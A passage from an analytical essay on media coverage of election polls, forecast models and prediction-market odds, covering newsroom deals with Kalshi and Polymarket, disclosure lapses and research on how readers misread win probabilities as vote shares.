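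This doesn't show that her support stayed the same. For someone who knew only these two polls, a rise would be about four times as likely as a fall. But people usually also know that opinion tends to move slowly. If real changes between polls are typically around half a point, the best estimate of her gain is about a tenth of a point. These estimates assume that the same firm did both polls in the same way. If two different firms did them, the differences in their methods would add further error to the comparison.

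Suppose the firm polls every week for two years and the candidate's support never changes. The poll will still differ from the previous week's by at least two points about 37% of the time. An editor who covers only those weeks will report only rises and falls, in about equal numbers. A single odd sample can easily produce two stories, a surge that week and a slip the next, when the sample is ordinary again. Every number in the coverage would be accurate, but readers would get the impression that support kept changing.

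### What the stories leave out

In *Reporting the polls*, Louwerse and van Dijk (2021) checked whether journalists read such differences correctly, using newspaper and news-website coverage from the last five weeks before the Dutch elections of 2010, 2012 and 2017. They started from a list of 16 items that the World Association for Public Opinion Research wants in every survey report. A news story has no room for a full questionnaire, so they scored articles on six of the most important details: sample size, dates, sampling method, how answers were collected, weighting and the population surveyed. They assessed the margin of error separately.

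Articles contained very little of this. In 2012, the year with the most articles, 14.5% of the stories mainly about a poll gave the sample size and 4.8% gave the dates. No story in any of the three years mentioned weighting.

The comparisons were often unsupported too. When a journalist wrote that one party was ahead of another, the gap was too small to support the claim 43% of the time. Claims that a party's support had changed between polls were unsupported 65% of the time. An unsupported claim may still turn out to be true. Some of these mistakes start with the pollsters. Louwerse and van Dijk cite a study of the 2008 Canadian election in which journalists always got a change wrong when the pollster had got it wrong first.

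The Dutch coverage was better when it used the Peilingwijzer, a polling average that gives each party a range, such as 15 to 19 seats, instead of a single number. An article had an estimated 74% chance of mentioning uncertainty when its source gave ranges, compared with 7% when the source gave an ordinary margin of error and 6% when it gave neither. Journalists were also much better at judging whether one party was really ahead of another. But they still reported trivial changes, writing that a party on 20 to 24 seats had gained a seat because it had previously been on 19 to 23.

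The ranges may be only part of the explanation. All of them came from one source, which Louwerse runs, and careful journalists may prefer careful sources. Experiments on ways of showing uncertainty can better separate the effect of the ranges from that preference.

Journalists in other countries have been no more forthcoming. In the studies Louwerse and van Dijk compiled, an average of 25% of reports gave the margin of error. Spanish newspapers gave it in only 46% of articles, although the law requires it. In Denmark, one study found it in 84% of 37 front-page broadsheet stories, but only 14% of the articles in Larsen and Fazekas's data mentioned uncertainty. The share depends heavily on which articles a researcher counts.

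German media have become more likely to report a poll's margin of error. Krause and Gahn, in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*, report that 2% of poll results in the German media came with one between 1980 and 2002, about 4% between 2005 and 2017, and 23% before the 2021 election. But of the 34 reports that gave a margin in 2021, 31 put it in a note under the chart or at the end of the article, and only three discussed it in the text.

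The margin of error is itself doubtful for many polls. The European Survey Research Association's *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026) points out that the standard calculation works only for random samples, and many online polls rely on volunteers. Pollsters can estimate a margin for these polls by assuming that weighting makes the sample behave like a random one, but the true uncertainty tends to be larger, and recruiting more volunteers doesn't help if they don't represent the population.

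### Do readers or journalists notice?

Readers can't be relied on to catch these errors. In *Coverage of Public Opinion Polls* (2024), researchers tested 495 readers on poll stories containing mistakes. They noticed the errors only when there were very many, and a lot of them rated flawed stories no differently from sound ones. An editor who publishes a misleading poll story is therefore unlikely to hear about it from readers.

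The same project asked 51 journalists about this kind of coverage. They admitted that it often contains errors and blamed both individual reporters and the way newsrooms work. They also did better than the readers on a test of polling knowledge, which suggests that ignorance isn't the whole problem. Ben Bogardus, who chairs the journalism department at Quinnipiac University, keeps a list of a dozen questions to ask before running a poll, such as who paid for it and how many people it surveyed. He told the news site Straight Arrow (*Inside America's political polling problem*) that many people with polling experience are retiring or leaving. Their replacements have to produce more stories, faster and with fewer resources, which leaves less time for such questions.

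### Choosing the pollster instead of the poll

Journalists can save time by sticking with a few pollsters they trust. *Uncertain Election Polls, Uncertain News Coverage* (Zhang, Lee and Pak, 2025) studied this practice in South Korea's presidential election of June 2025. In 18 days, 24 firms released 94 polls, about five a day. The researchers collected 1,728 stories from 67 outlets and used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to help match each story to the official register of polls.

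News outlets covered polling firms very unevenly. On average, a firm's poll had a 13% chance of appearing in a given outlet, but for the most widely covered firm the chance was 59%. Some firms got no coverage. Publishing more polls didn't seem to increase a firm's coverage, and the best-known firms got the most attention regardless. Small outlets ran about as many poll stories as large ones but relied more on little-known pollsters. Korean voters following the same race could therefore see largely different sets of polls, depending on where they got their news.

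Zhang and colleagues call the little-known firms less credible, but they measured how often outlets cited a firm, not how accurate its polls were. Sticking to familiar firms protects a newsroom from some bad polls, including fabricated ones. But if the familiar firms share an error, readers of the large outlets will get little warning of it.

### The election models of 2016

Newsrooms could also avoid depending on single polls by citing an election model, since no editor can steer a model's result by picking one poll. Models became popular after Nate Silver's success in 2008 and were widespread by 2016.

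*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that more than 9,800 articles on Google News mentioned election forecasts between 1 August and 7 November 2016, about 99 a day. This is a rough count. An earlier one from the same research project, in Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*, gives 15,500 articles for 2016, up from 3,860 in 2012 and 907 in 2008, and notes that the exact numbers fluctuate. By either count, millions of people could have come across a forecast without visiting a forecaster's site.

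Election forecasts also drew attention on television and online. Cable news channels mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day, and channels with liberal audiences did so more often. People on Twitter posted 281,661 links to the main forecasts and 28,416 to the main collections of polls. On the day before the election, forecasting sites had about half as much web traffic as the New York Times.

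The forecasts gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues blame the highest figures on forecasters who underestimated how large polling errors can be and how likely polls are to err in the same direction. So the forecasts prevented some misleading stories about single polls but spread the polls' shared error more widely.

Election forecasts also gave journalists a new number that they could misreport. According to Messing's *Projecting Confidence*, published in Towards Data Science, the news site Talking Points Memo presented a candidate's chance of winning as a share of the vote. By 2024 some newsrooms had moved away from forecasts. A piece published by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) describes forecasts as much less prominent than in 2016 and notes that NPR, the national radio network, avoids them.

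### Do averages make up for the selection?

Journalists can fairly reply that an unusual poll is news. It may be the first sign of a real shift, or the one poll that has escaped an error the others share. Zhang and colleagues note that some new polling firms made their names with unusual polls that proved strikingly accurate in elections many established pollsters got wrong. But many of these firms were badly wrong in later elections, as one would expect if luck had played a large part in their early success.

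Unusual polls are also more likely to be wrong than ordinary ones. Suppose ten firms each poll 1,000 people about a candidate whose true support is 50%. Even if every firm does everything right, her best result of the ten will overstate her support by about 2.4 points on average. ESRA describes a "file drawer" problem, in which striking polls get published and moderate, more accurate ones don't. It advises journalists to ask whether they would still report a poll if its result were unsurprising.

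An average shows how much a surprising poll should change the estimate. If nine polls put a candidate at 50% and a tenth puts her at 55%, the average is 50.5%. The tenth poll should raise the estimate by only half a point, unless there is some reason to trust it more than the others.

Averaging polls does smooth out apparent swings in a race. *What constitutes a good poll?* (2016), from the Princeton Election Consortium, described a presidential campaign full of melodrama in which the numbers had barely moved. The Consortium's estimate of Clinton's effective lead had stayed between 2.5 and 6.5 points, and the article advised readers to ignore single polls, especially surprising ones. That was good advice for judging whether the race had moved. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the polls share, and the steady average had Clinton comfortably ahead in a race she lost.

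An average also helps only the people who see it, and Newsweek put Talarico's further down the story than his best poll. Some stories cover the average itself as a horse race, as the Dutch stories did with one-seat gains. CJR's *Hanging off the Line* (2024) makes a similar complaint about that year's American election, when the polls and models mostly held up but journalists presented them in a way that left people unprepared for a decisive Trump win.

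Acting on the uncertainty in a polling average can also cause problems. In 2017 the Dutch broadcaster RTL planned to invite the four largest parties in the Peilingwijzer, a polling average, to a televised debate. The gap between the fourth and fifth parties was not statistically significant, so RTL invited five, and the two largest parties then pulled out.

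## How did market odds become news, and how are they presented?

Polls get into the news because journalists choose to report them, but market odds have also got there through contracts. Since late 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket have signed deals with news organisations, and in several cases the exchange appears to pay the outlet that quotes its prices.

### The deals

Some reporters quoted betting odds before their employers had agreements with an exchange. Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, used Kalshi's prices on air before CNN's deal with the company, according to InGame, a gambling trade site. Yahoo Finance made Polymarket its exclusive prediction-market partner in November 2025. CNN and CNBC signed with Kalshi the next month, and Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* called the CNN agreement Kalshi's first major news partnership. Legum reported in *How Kalshi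 infects the news* that CNBC also holds a minority stake in Kalshi.

Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, announced its deal with Polymarket in January 2026, four days after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An anonymous Polymarket trader had made more than $400,000 by betting on Maduro's removal hours before the raid, according to TheWrap's *Inside Media's Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets*. In April prosecutors charged a special forces soldier who had been involved in the operation.

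By then the newsletter platform Substack had also signed with Polymarket, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026). Fox became a Kalshi partner in April, TheWrap reported in *Fox Corp, Kalshi Strike Deal to Bring Prediction Data to TV, Streaming*. On 30 September CBS News said it would add Kalshi's prices to its midterm coverage. In a note with its video *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* (2026), CBS News discloses that Kalshi sponsors the use of the data.

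| Outlet | Exchange | What the deal provides | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Kalshi | Live data and an on-air ticker | CNN pays nothing for the data; Kalshi reportedly pays CNN | Axios, TheWrap |
| CNBC | Kalshi | On-air odds and a web page of markets that CNBC picks | Kalshi reportedly pays CNBC, including a fee for each new customer | Legum |
| Dow Jones | Polymarket | Data for reporters; plans to show odds on company earnings beside analysts' estimates | Undisclosed | TheWrap |
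| Substack | Polymarket | Live betting data | Undisclosed | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Fox | Kalshi | Data on television and streaming, but not in Fox News election coverage | Kalshi reportedly pays Fox | TheWrap |
| CBS News | Kalshi | Odds beside CBS's own polls | Kalshi sponsors the coverage | CBS News |

Under a March 2026 deal, the Associated Press sells Kalshi vote counts and race calls to show on its site. AP is not quoting Kalshi's odds, though critics often list it with the outlets that do.

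Reports conflict on who pays whom. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told Axios that CNN would not pay for the data. A source told TheWrap that Kalshi pays CNN, and CNN declined to discuss the terms. TheWrap describes the Fox deal as a "sponsored integration", meaning paid product placement, but *Kalshi Sells Prediction Market Data to Fox, Expanding Beyond Trading* (Chepkova, 2026) describes Kalshi as the seller. Fox and Kalshi may each be paying the other. Viewers can't tell whether Fox chose to buy the numbers or was paid to show them.

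The CNN and Dow Jones deals are exclusive, and so is CNBC's, according to Peña Gholam in *Kalshi Extends US Media Push with CNBC Deal After CNN Tie-Up*. Two of Kalshi's partners, CBS News and CNN, have had the same owner since 6 October, when Skydance, which already owned CBS News, completed its purchase of CNN's parent company, according to Sataua (2026) in *Most Americans oppose election betting*.

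Yahoo Finance took down its Polymarket page in April 2026 and their agreement has ended, according to *Yahoo Finance ends partnership with Polymarket* (Roush, 2026), though Polymarket still advertises with Yahoo.

The exchanges have a legal reason to want partnerships with news organisations. Many American states argue that they run illegal gambling businesses, while the companies want the federal derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to oversee them instead. Most of their trading is on sport, but Columbia Journalism Review suggests that visible markets on politics and economics help them look like financial platforms, and that news organisations lend them credibility.

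### From a price to a headline

CNN has a segment on market odds called "The Odds". Enten discusses a Kalshi price while a ticker of other Kalshi markets usually runs along the bottom of the screen. The segment ends with the words "brought to you by Kalshi prediction market". Kalshi reposts clips on X without that line.

Enten has labelled one Kalshi price the "GOP Chance to Hold the House". Vincent, who directs journalism and media ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, uses that example to ask what journalists should call these numbers. "Chance" is the simplest word, but it leaves out the fees, cautious betting and overpriced long shots that can make a price differ from the probability.

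CNBC's website tends to attribute the forecast to traders, and sometimes it omits the number. One headline had traders saying that Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt "will advance to runoff" in the Los Angeles mayoral race, but Pratt did not advance. Readers couldn't tell from the headline whether his contract cost 60 cents or 95. Traders as a group also don't make such predictions, since every contract has a trader on each side.

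CBS has been more careful. In *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their "Prediction Market Sponsor," Into Election Coverage*, Truthout reporter Zhang (2026) writes that the network labeled its graphic "Kalshi prediction market odds". Anthony Salvanto, who runs CBS's polling, told viewers that polls let people express how they feel, while markets show what traders think may happen. That wording makes the source and the type of number clear. Viewers need the explanation, because only 21% of Americans in a March Ipsos poll said they were very or somewhat familiar with prediction markets.

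Writing a price as a percentage also makes a bet look like a measurement. An American sportsbook would have shown Talarico's 76 cents as −317, meaning a bettor stakes $317 to win $100, and few readers would mistake that for a scientific estimate. According to O'Boyle (2026), the CFTC warned exchanges and brokers in August 2026 about using American odds. DraftKings and FanDuel, which had shown these odds by default in their prediction-market apps, will comply, O'Boyle reports. The warning concerned trading platforms, not newsrooms, but it pushes the industry further towards numbers that look like forecasts.

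### What the percentage leaves out

On 7 January 2026 Enten told CNN viewers that Kalshi's odds of the United States buying part of Greenland under Trump had risen from 12% to 36% in six days. He and his co-host, John Berman, then discussed a second market, which gave a 43% chance of the United States acquiring part of the island by any means. Berman said this meant a lot of people had made bets.

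A price shows only what a buyer and a seller agreed on, and two people are enough to set it. Legum's analysis of Kalshi's data found that the second market rose from 30% to 39% between 3 and 5 January on only $24,000 of "yes" trades, and briefly touched 60% on 4 January. Kalshi doesn't disclose how many people bet.

Other markets are much larger. Americans bet more than $1.3 billion on the midterms through Kalshi, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Kalshi's Tarek Mansour wants to "depolarize the conversation"* (2026). But a ticker shows a heavily traded Senate race the same way it shows a market that a few thousand dollars can move. Even in large election markets, most of the money can come from a few people. An August analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group, found that 1% of accounts made 68% of the trades by value in Polymarket's congressional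 markets, and that 80% of those markets had fewer than 100 accounts trading in them.

Reporting the trading volume would help, but the usual figures can mislead. They count each contract at its possible $1 payout, so someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 8 cents spends $80 but adds $1,000 to the total.

Exclusive deals also hide price differences between exchanges from viewers. CNN can't show Polymarket's odds, although Legum reports that Polymarket has much more trading on politics.

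Readers also need to know a contract's terms to interpret its percentage. Legum describes the Greenland contract as a bet on buying part of the island. TheWrap, reporting the same Enten segment and figures, described it as a bet on buying Greenland. Buying a few acres for a military base could make the first bet pay out, but not the second.

The terms mattered even more in a case that Vincent describes in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*. Bettors staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Iran would strike Israeli soil on 10 March 2026. Missiles that Israel intercepted didn't count. Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported that a missile had hit open ground, and bettors who stood to lose sent him death threats to make him change the story. Someone offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change it. Over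 90% of the trading took place after the event, so by then the price was closer to the odds on how one reporter's account would read than to a forecast about Iran.

### Who disclosed what

Legum's article, a joint investigation by the newsletters Popular Information and Public Notice, found 58 CNBC articles between December 2025 and early July 2026 that did little more than advertise a Kalshi market. It also found at least 115 CNN segments of "The Odds".

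Some CNBC stories disclose that the network and Kalshi have "a commercial relationship that includes customer acquisition and a minority investment." CNBC covered Kalshi without disclosing this in at least 22 cases, at least 11 of them between 10 June and 2 July. Disclosure on air was also inconsistent. On 26 June the host Andrew Ross Sorkin brought up Kalshi's 9.5% odds with Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California. The screen showed the odds with a QR code for Kalshi, and none of the hosts mentioned the network's financial interest.

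These figures come from a journalists' tally, not a systematic content analysis. Whether an article does "little more than advertise" a market is a matter of judgement, and Legum gives no rule for deciding. The 22 cases may not all be among the 58 articles, so dividing 22 by 58 would not give a reliable rate. A study modelled on Larsen and Fazekas's work on Danish polls would start with a full list of markets, including those journalists ignored, and record how often stories gave the trading volume or explained the contract.

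CNBC answered that it discloses commercial relationships when they are "directly relevant to the story" and that Kalshi's data is public. Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* tested that answer by comparing similar articles. A May story on traders' odds that Elon Musk would become a trillionaire as SpaceX went public included the disclosure, but a June story on Kalshi traders' doubts about SpaceX reaching Mars did not. CNBC didn't explain how it decides what is relevant, and it is hard to think of a principle that separates the two stories.

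Kalshi replied that "People aren't dumb" and can decide for themselves after seeing the disclosures. That doesn't help with the stories that had none.

### The exchanges' own posts

Kalshi and Polymarket also reach the public directly. Vincent notes that Polymarket uses labels such as "BREAKING" and "JUST IN" on social media, and that in April 2026 Google News briefly listed its betting pages as news. The New Republic's *The Media's Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil's Bargain* reports that Polymarket, which its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, calls "News 2.0", has a history of amplifying false information on its social media pages. The article gives no examples, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. In an August letter to both companies, Senator Padilla's office (2026) raised the issue of election misinformation on their platforms.

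A Wall Street Journal investigation, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) summarises, found that creators paid to promote Polymarket had posted videos of simulated trades and exaggerated winnings on sites built to look like Polymarket. Many didn't say they were being paid. Polymarket said it would review its promotional practices. To the Journal's credit, it published the investigation months after its publisher had gone into business with Polymarket.

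### Should journalists quote the odds at all?

Editors who use market odds make fairly modest claims for them. David Cho, CNBC's editor-in-chief, told TheWrap that they are "not the definitive word" but add something on questions that pollsters rarely ask, such as who will next chair the Federal Reserve. Odds also change faster than polls. In 2024 traders lowered Joe Biden's chances before his debate with Trump was over, while a careful poll would have taken days.

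Because an exchange produces new prices at all hours, an editor can always find a change to report, even if it is only noise. A newspaper that relies on polls has to wait for a new one before it can write that a candidate has gained.

Nolly Evans, who runs the Wall Street Journal's digital business, defends the odds against worries about insiders by pointing out that newspapers report on shares even though insider trading happens there too. The comparison is limited because a share price is a fact about what the share costs, whereas readers would naturally take the Journal's March headline, "Polymarket Bets See Over 70% Chance of U.S. Forces Entering Iran", as information about a war.

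Cho and the critics disagree less than they seem to about what the odds measure. Cho describes them as what the crowds think. Nathaniel Rakich, the former FiveThirtyEight editor, told CJR that they are the conventional wisdom "of the type of people who put bets on elections". The two sides differ over whether that belongs in the news. G. Elliott Morris, who runs a rival forecast, says in the same article that nobody has to report the odds and that journalists do it "because we are suckers."

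Mansour claims much more for the odds than Cho does. The day after the midterms he wrote that the elites "live in a bubble" and are no match for what the "everyday man" knows and expresses by trading. Nate Silver replied, "Give me a break" (LoGiurato, 2026, *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab*). Other forecasters complained that Kalshi was promoting a track record that largely belonged to them. Their complaint is fair if prices mostly repackage polls and models, as the research on accuracy suggests.

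The claim about the everyday man also fits badly with evidence on who makes the prices accurate. Vincent cites researchers at London Business School and Yale who analysed 1.72 million accounts and found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right level. The rest mainly supplied the money that the skilled traders won. If that is right, a good price reflects what a small, well-informed group expects rather than what the public expects, though it may still be worth quoting.

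In *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism*, Jonathan Reiss (2026), co-founder of a campaign group called the Media and Democracy Project, objects to news outlets reporting market odds even if the odds are accurate. He calls the practice "casino journalism" and argues that predictions crowd out reporting on what candidates would do. He cites the press critic Jay Rosen's advice to cover "not the odds, but the stakes." This is plausible, but Reiss doesn't measure it. Some segments on the odds may have replaced segments on polls, which would leave the amount of reporting on the stakes unchanged.

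The critics' best argument is about money. Kalshi's prices are public, so CNN could quote them for free. Popular Information asks why Kalshi would pay unless the payment buys more coverage than the networks would otherwise give. CNN says the data doesn't affect its editorial independence and complements other sources such as polling. Payment doesn't make a price wrong, and companies often sponsor sound journalism. But it probably affects which numbers viewers see and how often, as agreements with polling firms seem to have done in Denmark. Newspapers usually pay their pollsters, though, whereas Kalshi is paying the newsroom.

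Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter on prediction markets, thinks the odds have a place in journalism, with caveats. He worries that outlets may insert them into the news without making clear that somebody paid for them. Jonathan Cohen, a gambling policy specialist, told The New Republic that "any sliver of doubt" about a newsroom's independence damages its reason to exist. In the same article, the industry consultant Steve Ruddock answers that a scandal at an exchange would look like one at any outside supplier, and the newsroom could say "that's not us". CNBC would find that harder to say because it owns part of its supplier.

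### Newsroom rules

Most of the rules adopted so far deal with conflicts of interest. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, has barred all its staff from betting on news events, including events they don't cover. The BBC can't take advertising from the exchanges because British regulators class them as gambling. Reiss wants outlets to publish the terms of their deals, give up any that let them profit from an exchange's success, and forbid reporters to cite markets as valid forecasts.

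Fox News has kept Kalshi's data out of its election coverage because it has its own election data team. This is probably the most important limit in any of Kalshi's partnerships, since viewers are most likely to see odds beside polls and confuse the two during elections.

Vincent advises reporters to explain that a price reflects bettors' beliefs weighted by their money, and never to use it as a substitute for a poll. They should be especially wary of local races, where a market may have attracted only a few hundred dollars. If an open contract depends on the event they are covering, they should know its terms before they talk to sources, who may have bets that depend on the wording.

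The Associated Press stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, now has an entry on prediction markets. According to PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for Back-to-School, Football, Midterm Elections and More* (2026), the AP defines them as platforms where people can bet on the outcome of an event, and tells reporters to note that the industry and some regulators don't consider this gambling. The PR Newswire summary includes no guidance on whether a reporter may call a 76-cent contract a 76% chance.

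## How do people read a probability?

When a news ticker shows "76%", viewers have to work out what it is a percentage of. Some mistake a win probability for a vote share, or expect a landslide because the number is large. Some may treat a likely event as certain, and some blame the forecaster when the less likely outcome happens. The experimental evidence is strongest for the confusion between a candidate's chance of winning and the size of their lead.

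### From a vote share to a win probability

In a two-candidate race, a forecaster can turn an expected vote share into a win probability with one formula:

P(win) = Φ((expected share − 50%) / standard deviation)

The expected share is the forecaster's average estimate of the candidate's vote. Subtracting the 50% needed to win gives the candidate's cushion. The standard deviation is the typical size of the forecast's error in percentage points, and it should cover total survey error, not just sampling error. Dividing the cushion by the standard deviation gives the number of typical errors it would take to erase the cushion. Φ, the Greek letter phi, is the function that converts this number into a probability, using the area under a bell curve. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

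Suppose a candidate's expected vote share is 52%, two points above the 50% needed to win. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the candidate has a 98% chance of winning. The chance falls to 84% with a standard deviation of 2 points and to 69% with 4 points.

| Expected share | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 52% | 98% | 84% | 69% |
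| 55% | over 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

The formula reproduces the Texas forecast from Call the Map fairly well. The site had Talarico ahead by 0.7 points, and the middle 80% of its simulated leads spanned 15.4 points. On a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 6 points for the lead, or 3 points for Talarico's share. His cushion was half his lead, or 0.35 points. Dividing by 3 gives about 0.12, and Φ(0.12) is 55%, the same chance of winning that the site published.

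Readers can't convert an expected vote share into a chance of winning from a news story, because stories rarely give the standard deviation. Even forecasters disagree about the conversion. In 2016 they argued less about Hillary Clinton's expected share than about what it meant for her chance of winning, so their estimates of that chance ranged from 70% to 99%. In a simple two-way race, a forecaster who expected her to get 52% of the vote would give her a 70% chance if the standard deviation were 3.8 points and a 99% chance if it were 0.9. The Electoral College complicates the real calculation, but small differences in assumed error can still produce very different headlines.

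### Mistaking a chance for a lead

Westwood and colleagues tested how people interpret a candidate's expected vote share and chance of winning. They described an invented Senate race to 4,151 members of Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of survey respondents. Candidate A was well qualified and shared most of the reader's views, while candidate B was less qualified and did not. Everyone then read a projection from "a prominent group of statisticians". One group saw candidate A's expected vote share, which the researchers varied at random from 45% to 55%. Another saw A's chance of winning, which ranged from 13% to 87%, and a third saw both.

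People who saw the chance of winning were more certain who would win than people who saw the vote share. The difference was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little over a quarter of one step on the five-point scale they had used to answer. The effect was larger when candidate A was ahead.

The effect on the expected vote was much bigger, at about 8 percentage points. People who read that A had an 87% chance of winning expected A to get 64.6% of the vote on average, while people who read that A would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5%.

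Some people gave the win probability as their estimate of the vote share. Among those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, or 10.3% with a slightly looser cut-off. The researchers therefore say that roughly one person in ten confuses the two. When people saw both numbers, the figure fell to 2.1%.

Copying can't explain the whole error, though. If 8.6% of the people who read "87% chance" answered 87, the other answers must still have averaged about 62.5%. Most of the people who gave those answers seem to have understood that 87% wasn't a vote share, but still pictured a far bigger win than the forecast implied.

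This experiment can't show exactly how far readers of the vote share underrated A's chance, because the researchers treated "55%, plus or minus 2" as equivalent to an 87% chance. A margin of 2 points implies a standard deviation of about 1, which gives a chance above 99.9%. An 87% chance requires a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The mismatch arose because the researchers based the margin on the error in an average of 20 surveys, and the probability on the much wider spread of individual surveys. It probably did little harm, because only half of the people who saw a vote share also saw the margin, and seeing it didn't change their answers. The 64.6% estimate is still clearly a mistake, since a 55% vote share would imply that chance only if the standard deviation were 13 points.

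Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, used real forecasts instead. Between August and November 2016, they showed 1,244 Americans FiveThirtyEight's current forecast of either Clinton's chance of winning or her vote share, and asked them to estimate the other. They asked what the website was predicting, not what participants themselves expected, to limit the influence of partisan hopes. Participants erred in the same directions as the Pew panel.

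| Experiment | People saw | They estimated | Average answer | Matching forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues | 87% chance | vote share | 64.6% | 55% |
| Westwood and colleagues | 55% vote share | chance | 59.6% | 87% |
| Urminsky and colleagues | 75.4% chance | vote share | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Urminsky and colleagues | 52.7% vote share | chance | 59.3% | 74.1% |

In the 2016 experiment, readers who saw the probability of winning took a 5-point lead to be a 21-point lead. Readers who saw the vote share made the opposite mistake and put the leader's chance of winning closer to 50% than the model's estimate.

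A reader who thinks elections are much harder to predict than they are could make both mistakes. Someone who believed forecasts typically miss by 11 to 15 points, instead of about 4, would give roughly these answers. Urminsky and colleagues raise a similar possibility, but they also suggest people may just use different rules of thumb for chances and for margins.

The public may also have been right and the model wrong, especially in 2016. To rule this out, the researchers used a problem with a known answer. A jar held 99 red and green marbles in unknown proportions, with every possible number of red ones equally likely. A statistician drew 20 marbles, putting each one back, and used the sample to calculate the expected margin between red and green and the chance of a red majority. If 12 of the 20 were red, for example, the jar should contain about 18 more red marbles than green, and the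 chance of a red majority is 81%. The 197 participants saw one of these two figures and estimated the other, with a bonus for accuracy. They overestimated the margin and underestimated the chance for all four samples they saw. They had all the information they needed, but few people could work out the answer without a computer, so the experiment mainly shows that intuition is a poor substitute for calculation.

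The pattern has held up well. *High Chances and Close Margins* (Shen and Urminsky, 2019), a longer version of the work, reports five studies with 2,486 participants and nine replications with another 2,420.

The confusion causes only small errors when the margin is small, Urminsky said in a comment quoted in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). His team's basketball experiment supports this. People who saw the predicted point spread underestimated the favourite's chance in three games, but not in the one where the favourite had only a 54% chance. But the margin has to be very small. Clinton's expected lead was only 5 points, and the errors there were large. A race can be close in votes and still have lopsided odds, as the Texas Senate race did.

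### A test in a real election

In the American experiments, people judged invented candidates or guessed a website's numbers. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, studied expectations about a real election, using The Economist's actual forecast. Between 1 and 8 April 2022, just before the first round of the French presidential election, they asked 2,934 French respondents what they expected to happen.

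The forecast came in three formats: projected vote shares, the probability that each candidate would reach the second round, and a description of that probability in words. Participants saw none, some or all of these, in one of eight combinations. They then estimated the first-round vote shares of Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen and one other candidate, and named the two candidates they expected to reach the second round.

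People tended to overestimate the candidates' votes. Seeing the projected vote shares alone lowered the average estimate for Macron by nearly 5 points, bringing it closer to both the forecast and the eventual result. Seeing the probabilities alone raised the estimate by about as much, making it less accurate than the estimate from people who had seen no forecast. When people saw vote shares and probabilities together, the two effects cancelled out. The verbal descriptions made little difference.

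Seeing vote shares and probabilities together did help people work out who would go through. Only the groups that saw both were significantly better than the no-forecast group at naming Macron and Le Pen. With eight conditions and several outcomes, some comparisons will look significant by chance. The result for the group that saw all three formats was only narrowly significant (p = 0.041), but the result for the group that saw only vote shares and probabilities is harder to dismiss (p = 0.004).

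These effects may not be the same size in a two-candidate race. A candidate can be almost certain to reach a French runoff with a quarter of the vote, so the gap between the probability and the vote share is far wider than it would be in Texas. It also seems a little unfair to fault probability forecasts for not teaching people vote shares, since they don't state them. Barnfield and colleagues make this point themselves, and say that a forecast's value depends on what it is meant to help people do.

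Their results also qualify the idea that probabilities make people overconfident. The researchers asked for the lowest and highest vote each candidate could plausibly get, and people who saw probabilities gave wider ranges for Macron, Le Pen and Valérie Pécresse. In the Pew panel, people who saw a probability became more certain of the winner. Both findings can be right, because a reader can feel surer about who will win while being less sure of each candidate's vote.

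### A percentage of what?

Weather forecasts have given the public probabilities for much longer than election models have, and people misread those too. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York in the autumn of 2002. It asked them whether the phrase means rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last.

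About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' answer. In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was "30% of the time". Several people in New York and Berlin instead thought that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of every 100 clouds would be black.

The researchers blame the forecast more than the public. A probability for a single event leaves out what the percentage is a percentage of, so people assume whatever seems natural. The researchers describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

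In an election, it is natural to read a percentage as a share of voters. This may be why 38% of the participants in the Pew panel experiment gave the same number for candidate A's vote share and A's chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues take this as a sign that many people think in vote shares by default, although some of the 38% probably just answered "50" twice to get through the survey.

Seeing probabilities in forecasts doesn't seem to teach people quickly what they mean. New Yorkers, who had seen chances of rain in the media since 1965, did best, but people in Amsterdam, who had seen them since 1975, did no better than people in cities where they had barely appeared. People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were more likely to choose the right answer, but the correlation was only 0.2. American students did not do especially well either. According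 to *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues asked 450 of them about rain forecasts, and Joslyn said only about half the population knows what a 20% chance of rain means.

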